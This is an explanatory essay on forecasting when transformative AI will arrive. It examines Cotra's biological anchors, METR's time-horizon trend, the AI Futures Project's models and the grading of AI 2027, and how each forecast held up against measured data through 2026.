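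When two comparisons address the same question, it is more useful to ask for a cause, as Yudkowsky does. The space programme was funded by taxpayers and earned no money directly, so it slowed when politicians cut its budget. This cause is weaker for AI because AI companies already have large revenues, though funding could still fall if investors lost confidence. Self-driving cars were slow to arrive because a rare mistake can kill someone. That cause also applies to AI in medicine or in running a power station, but much less to AI in mathematics, where a proof checker catches mistakes before they do harm. The comparison therefore implies that AI will progress quickly where computers can check its work and slowly elsewhere, which fits what has happened so far.

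People can also guard against choosing a convenient analogy by deciding in advance what would make them give it up. Carlini asks anyone who thinks language models have a fundamental limit to name something the models will never do. In March 2025 he suggested several candidates, and thought the hardest for AI might be producing new knowledge. AI has since produced new proofs, so anyone who chose that limit should now reconsider. Someone who trusts the AlexNet analogy could similarly say how many years of disappointing progress, despite growing compute, would change their mind.

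### Showing that a change is possible and saying when it will come

The analogy is a strong reply to people who reject transformative AI because they cannot imagine it. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 could answer such questions. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his exams by 2029, after an earlier model got a D. GPT-4 got an A about two months later. Carlini admits to the same mistake. He had long dismissed language models as toys with no practical use.

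A single example is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot go from barely useful to better than experts within fourteen years, even if people chose AlexNet because of what it led to. The example also shows that disbelief is a poor guide, since most people who saw AlexNet in 2012 would have felt the same disbelief about an AI that solves a Millennium Prize problem. Being able to imagine something is also weak evidence that it will happen. People in the 1960s could easily imagine a base on the Moon, but none followed.

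Forecasting a date is much harder, because it requires knowing how large the next step is and how fast the inputs will grow. Aschenbrenner argues that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, rather than how many years. He expects effective compute to grow quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, so he thinks AGI will probably arrive either this decade or much later.

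His reasoning gives very different dates for AGI depending on which past step one repeats. He expects about 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the four years after GPT-4, or 1.25 a year. If AGI needs a step only as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, it arrives in about 2027. If it needs a step as large as the one from AlexNet to GPT-4, about 13 orders of magnitude, it arrives in about 2033 at the same pace. If growth slows after 2030 to 1.25 orders of magnitude a *decade*, roughly the pace of Moore's law at its best, the larger step takes until about 2064. One can't tell from the history which step is the right one to repeat.

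## Can a quantitative model of AI progress be tested early?

Aschenbrenner's date for AGI depended on a guess about how much AI still has to improve. Someone who rejects the date may not know whether they disagree with that guess or with his forecast of computing power. A quantitative model separates these questions by splitting one judgement, such as "AGI is 30 years away", into several numbers. Researchers can check some of them long before anyone knows the date.

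### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI would arrive. Scott Alexander explained her model two years later in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The model compares the compute needed to train a transformative AI with the compute that somebody could afford each year. The forecast date is the year when the affordable compute reaches the amount needed.

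Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra used living things as reference points, or anchors. The brain has about $10^{15}$ synapses, each of which fires about once a second and does roughly one operation each time. That makes $10^{15}$ operations a second, and Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times as many. Training the AI would take far more compute, and the amount would depend on how long it took to get feedback on how well the AI had done. Feedback might take less than a second, as with a slot machine, or ten years, as with founding a company.

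She made three other estimates. She based one on the operations a brain performs as a person grows up, and another on those performed by all animals since nervous systems evolved. For the last, she treated the human genome as if it were the AI's parameters.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes | $10^{30}$ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours | $10^{33}$ | 30% |
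| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | $10^{36}$ | 15% |
| One human childhood | $10^{24}$ | 5% |
| All of evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| Human genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |

The weights Alexander lists add up to 90%. The estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, and a pessimist could fairly say that range is too wide to count as an estimate.

In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations, so $10^{33}$ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, and the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach \$1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Her assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

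A simplified version shows how the parts combine. Take the middle requirement of $10^{33}$ operations, and let algorithms halve it every two and a half years. By 2025 it has fallen to $2.5 \times 10^{32}$, and \$1 billion buys $4 \times 10^{26}$, which is too little by a factor of about 625,000. From then on, algorithms and prices each narrow the gap by a factor of 1.32 a year, and spending narrows it by 1.41. The combined factor is 2.46, so the gap closes after

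$$\frac{\ln 625{,}000}{\ln 2.46} \approx 15 \text{ years}$$

or in about 2040. Cotra's median was later, partly because she also gave weight to much larger requirements.

### The input that was wrong

By 2026 researchers had enough data to check several of these inputs. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander drew on John Crox's comparison of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model with figures from Epoch AI. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

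Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 they expected. When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

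The simplified calculation gives a consistent result. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and nothing else changes, the gap closes in about 2030, ten years sooner.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on something so broad. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and progress was much faster at the frontier of AI. Her adjustment was in the wrong direction, but most of the error came from the study, since even its unadjusted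 rate gives a date of about 2036 in the simplified model.

Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet to test other assumptions, and in 2022 Alexander changed several at once. He used the faster rate for algorithms, but he also assumed lower spending and slower price declines, and he changed the weights. These changes partly cancelled out, so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 and the model looked robust. Varying one input at a time might have shown him how much the result depended on algorithms.

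Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified a related fault. The model used fixed numbers for the rates of improvement instead of ranges, so its forecast was overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would not have changed Cotra's conclusion. They thought that if the model had given 2030, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded respectable. Alexander replied that she had used the only relevant study available and had been roughly right about everything else. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date.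 Nobody can know what she would have done, but modelers could prevent this suspicion by committing to their inputs before calculating the date.

### Are the anchors relevant at all?

Yudkowsky had attacked the whole method in December 2021. His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. Like Cotra, Moravec compared computers with the brain. His forecast of computing power was nearly perfect, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the comparison itself was the mistake. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that people who don't know how the brain uses computation, or how AGI will use it, can't learn about one from the other.

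Alexander illustrated the objection with an imaginary Victorian who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he decides that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. Ships double in length about every 18 years, so he predicts 2052. Even if his friends had checked the lengths of new ships every decade and found that they matched his trend exactly, the forecast would have been just as absurd.

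Yudkowsky also doubted that a single rate could describe progress in algorithms. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, someone using only 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should be able to match any AI of 2021, which seemed absurd. Paul Christiano's results from chess suggest why both sides were partly right. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, but no realistic amount of compute would make the 1995 program play as well as the modern one. The measured rate of progress depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison, and Cotra's figure went wrong for the same reason.

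Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would probably find a better approach before 2050. Most forecasters now agree with him about the date. Alexander gives him credit for that but thinks no new approach has been needed so far, since more compute and steadily better algorithms explain most of the progress. Models that reason at length before answering might count as a new approach, but Yudkowsky did not define the term precisely enough to settle this.

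Alexander calls the model's history encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that looks impressive today. But he is comparing the corrected date with current opinion, not with the date AGI actually arrives. If AGI arrives in 2045, the original model will have been closer than the corrected one.

One of the anchors, the compute estimate based on a human childhood, has already failed a test. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute and did not transform the economy. The smallest brain-based estimate, $10^{30}$ operations with 2020 methods, is close to being tested. Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2025. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ operations with 2020 methods, roughly a tenth of the estimate. If companies go well past the estimate and AI is still not transformative,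 people should give more weight to the larger estimates.

### METR's time-horizon trend

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses measurements of current AI instead of biological anchors. Its model forecasts when an Automated Coder will exist, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The original version of the model relied on METR's time horizons.

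These horizons have grown exponentially, and their growth has recently sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the 210-day rate and 6.5-fold at the 135-day rate.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known, although it had to guess for some tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a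 factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Measurements become very uncertain at long task lengths. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a task length of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had only 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least occasionally. By March she expected the true figure to exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

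Cotra also questioned whether a time horizon still makes sense for such tasks. Several people can't usefully share the search for one bug, but a month-long project can be divided into parts, and a project that takes years nearly always can. An AI that reliably handles two weeks of work might therefore manage a project of any length by splitting it up. She doubts this would fully work, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole. If it did work, the horizon needed for full automation would be far shorter than the projects themselves.

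### From a time horizon to a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought an AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a year. The longest horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 10.4 times. With a doubling every four months, that takes about three and a half years, until autumn 2029.

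Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, because the model allows each doubling to take less time than the last. Suppose the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less. Then $n$ doublings take

$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{n}}{0.1} \text{ months}$$

The 10.4 doublings take about 27 months, until summer 2028. After 40 months the horizon becomes infinite.

The AI Futures Project defends this assumption by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than exponentially. In a discussion on the project's blog, a physicist objected that nobody programs for more than about 40 years, so a horizon of ten years would already be superhuman. The physicist added that chess programs are far better than any person but do not solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo accepted that someone could reasonably keep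 the ordinary exponential and set a lower horizon requirement instead.

The two curves give dates more than a year apart, but a year of data would hardly help to choose between them. In that year, the time horizon would grow 8-fold on the exponential curve and about 10-fold on the accelerating one. That difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which spans a factor of 12.

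The requirement is even harder to check. Kokotajlo had set it at three years of work, then reduced it to one after seeing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. That change moved the simple exponential forecast about six months earlier, but he had no measurement to show which figure was right. Eli Lifland, another of the model's authors, had set the requirement at about 125 years, which takes seven more doublings to reach than one year does.

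### Research speed-up and revenue

The project acknowledged these weaknesses. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other methods and gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

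Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The time remaining is then

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The target is clearer than for time horizons, but the starting point is not. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, and that would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought people who expected AI to help them had been less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date until spring 2030.

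The other method uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI ability. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much the company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project admits that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his numbers. Cotra's model also seemed to have independent support, because four of her six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, as did Metaculus and the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Most of those forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates.

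### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* described month by month how AI might automate its own research in 2027, so its authors can compare each stage with events. They published it in April 2025 as a fast scenario. Alexander, who helped write it, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as about the 80th percentile for speed. The authors therefore expected events to run somewhat slower than the scenario.

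For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company's valuation rising from \$300 billion in April 2025 to \$500 billion in June. OpenAI's valuation took until October to reach \$500 billion, so it rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about \$20 billion a year compared with a predicted \$18 billion.

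In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging first within categories such as revenue and test scores. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. By August they estimated 70–90%, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. Progress on one of these tests, SWE-bench Verified, had been surprisingly slow, so some of the increase may come from dropping those predictions.

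The overall figure also combines measures that matter much more to the forecast with others that matter less. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that coding uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% mainly reflected test scores and data centres. Uplift is the most relevant measure because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland had since decided that uplift in early 2025 was lower than they first thought, so the scenario started from too high a figure. In reply to the critique, Kokotajlo said that revenue had overtaken the scenario's prediction.

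The time-horizon prediction shows how easily such a test can go wrong. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. A reader noticed that the curve published with *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year, and called this strong evidence against it. The curve was too high, but its authors later found that they had drawn it incorrectly. Reality was moving at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which is the better test of what they told the public, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, which is the better test of the model itself. The blogger titotal had already criticised the model at length in June 2025. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism.

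Someone who trusts the grading can use it as another forecast. The project calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continue at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 if they continue at 60%.

### The dates move later, then earlier

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the authors' medians moved in both directions. The milestones in the table differ. An intelligence explosion is rapid self-improvement by AI, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI for which a company would give up even the best human researchers.

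| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December dates came with a new version of the model. One of its authors wrote that the result clashed with his intuition, but that his intuition was probably wrong. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. The forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, and Kokotajlo's median returned to 2028.

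Changing a forecast three times in 19 months is not a fault in itself, since even a consistent forecaster should expect revisions. On average, the squares of all the changes in the expected date, up to the event itself, add up to the variance of the first forecast. Three changes of about a year and a half each, roughly what Kokotajlo made, correspond to a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3 \times 1.5^2} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

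and most people who forecast AGI are less certain than that.

The revisions do show how little the authors can learn by comparing an old forecast with their current one. In August, Lifland looked back at *AI 2027*. Its model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown errors. He was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate, but three months later he expected an even more capable AI in 2027.

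### A prediction that failed

When the December version appeared, a reader asked whether anyone could test it before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended. The model also forecasts how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that forecast failed a test within a year, when outsiders published an estimate of the speedup in November 2026.

METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is about $2^{0.8}$. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had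 given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the true acceleration is 1.3, AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.2, and it is much less clear that the model failed. Outsiders can't easily judge the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

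Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the model that matched the new estimate. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the date became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Filtering runs is the right way to update a model if its structure is correct and its inputs are uncertain. But if the structure is wrong, the few remaining runs may fit the data by accident. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

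Several other, simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these rely on recent data from Anthropic, so one unusual year at that company could skew them all.

A model that can absorb any result by changing its inputs is hard to refute. The AI Futures Project has reduced this problem by publishing its old distributions, which is how readers know about the 4%. But in August it decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so nobody will be able to score its forecast dates directly if governments or companies slow development down.

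Even a model that predicts the speed-up correctly has to assume that progress on measurable work carries over to the rest of research. METR began testing this in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI kept improving exponentially on some tasks whose results a computer can check. But when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.
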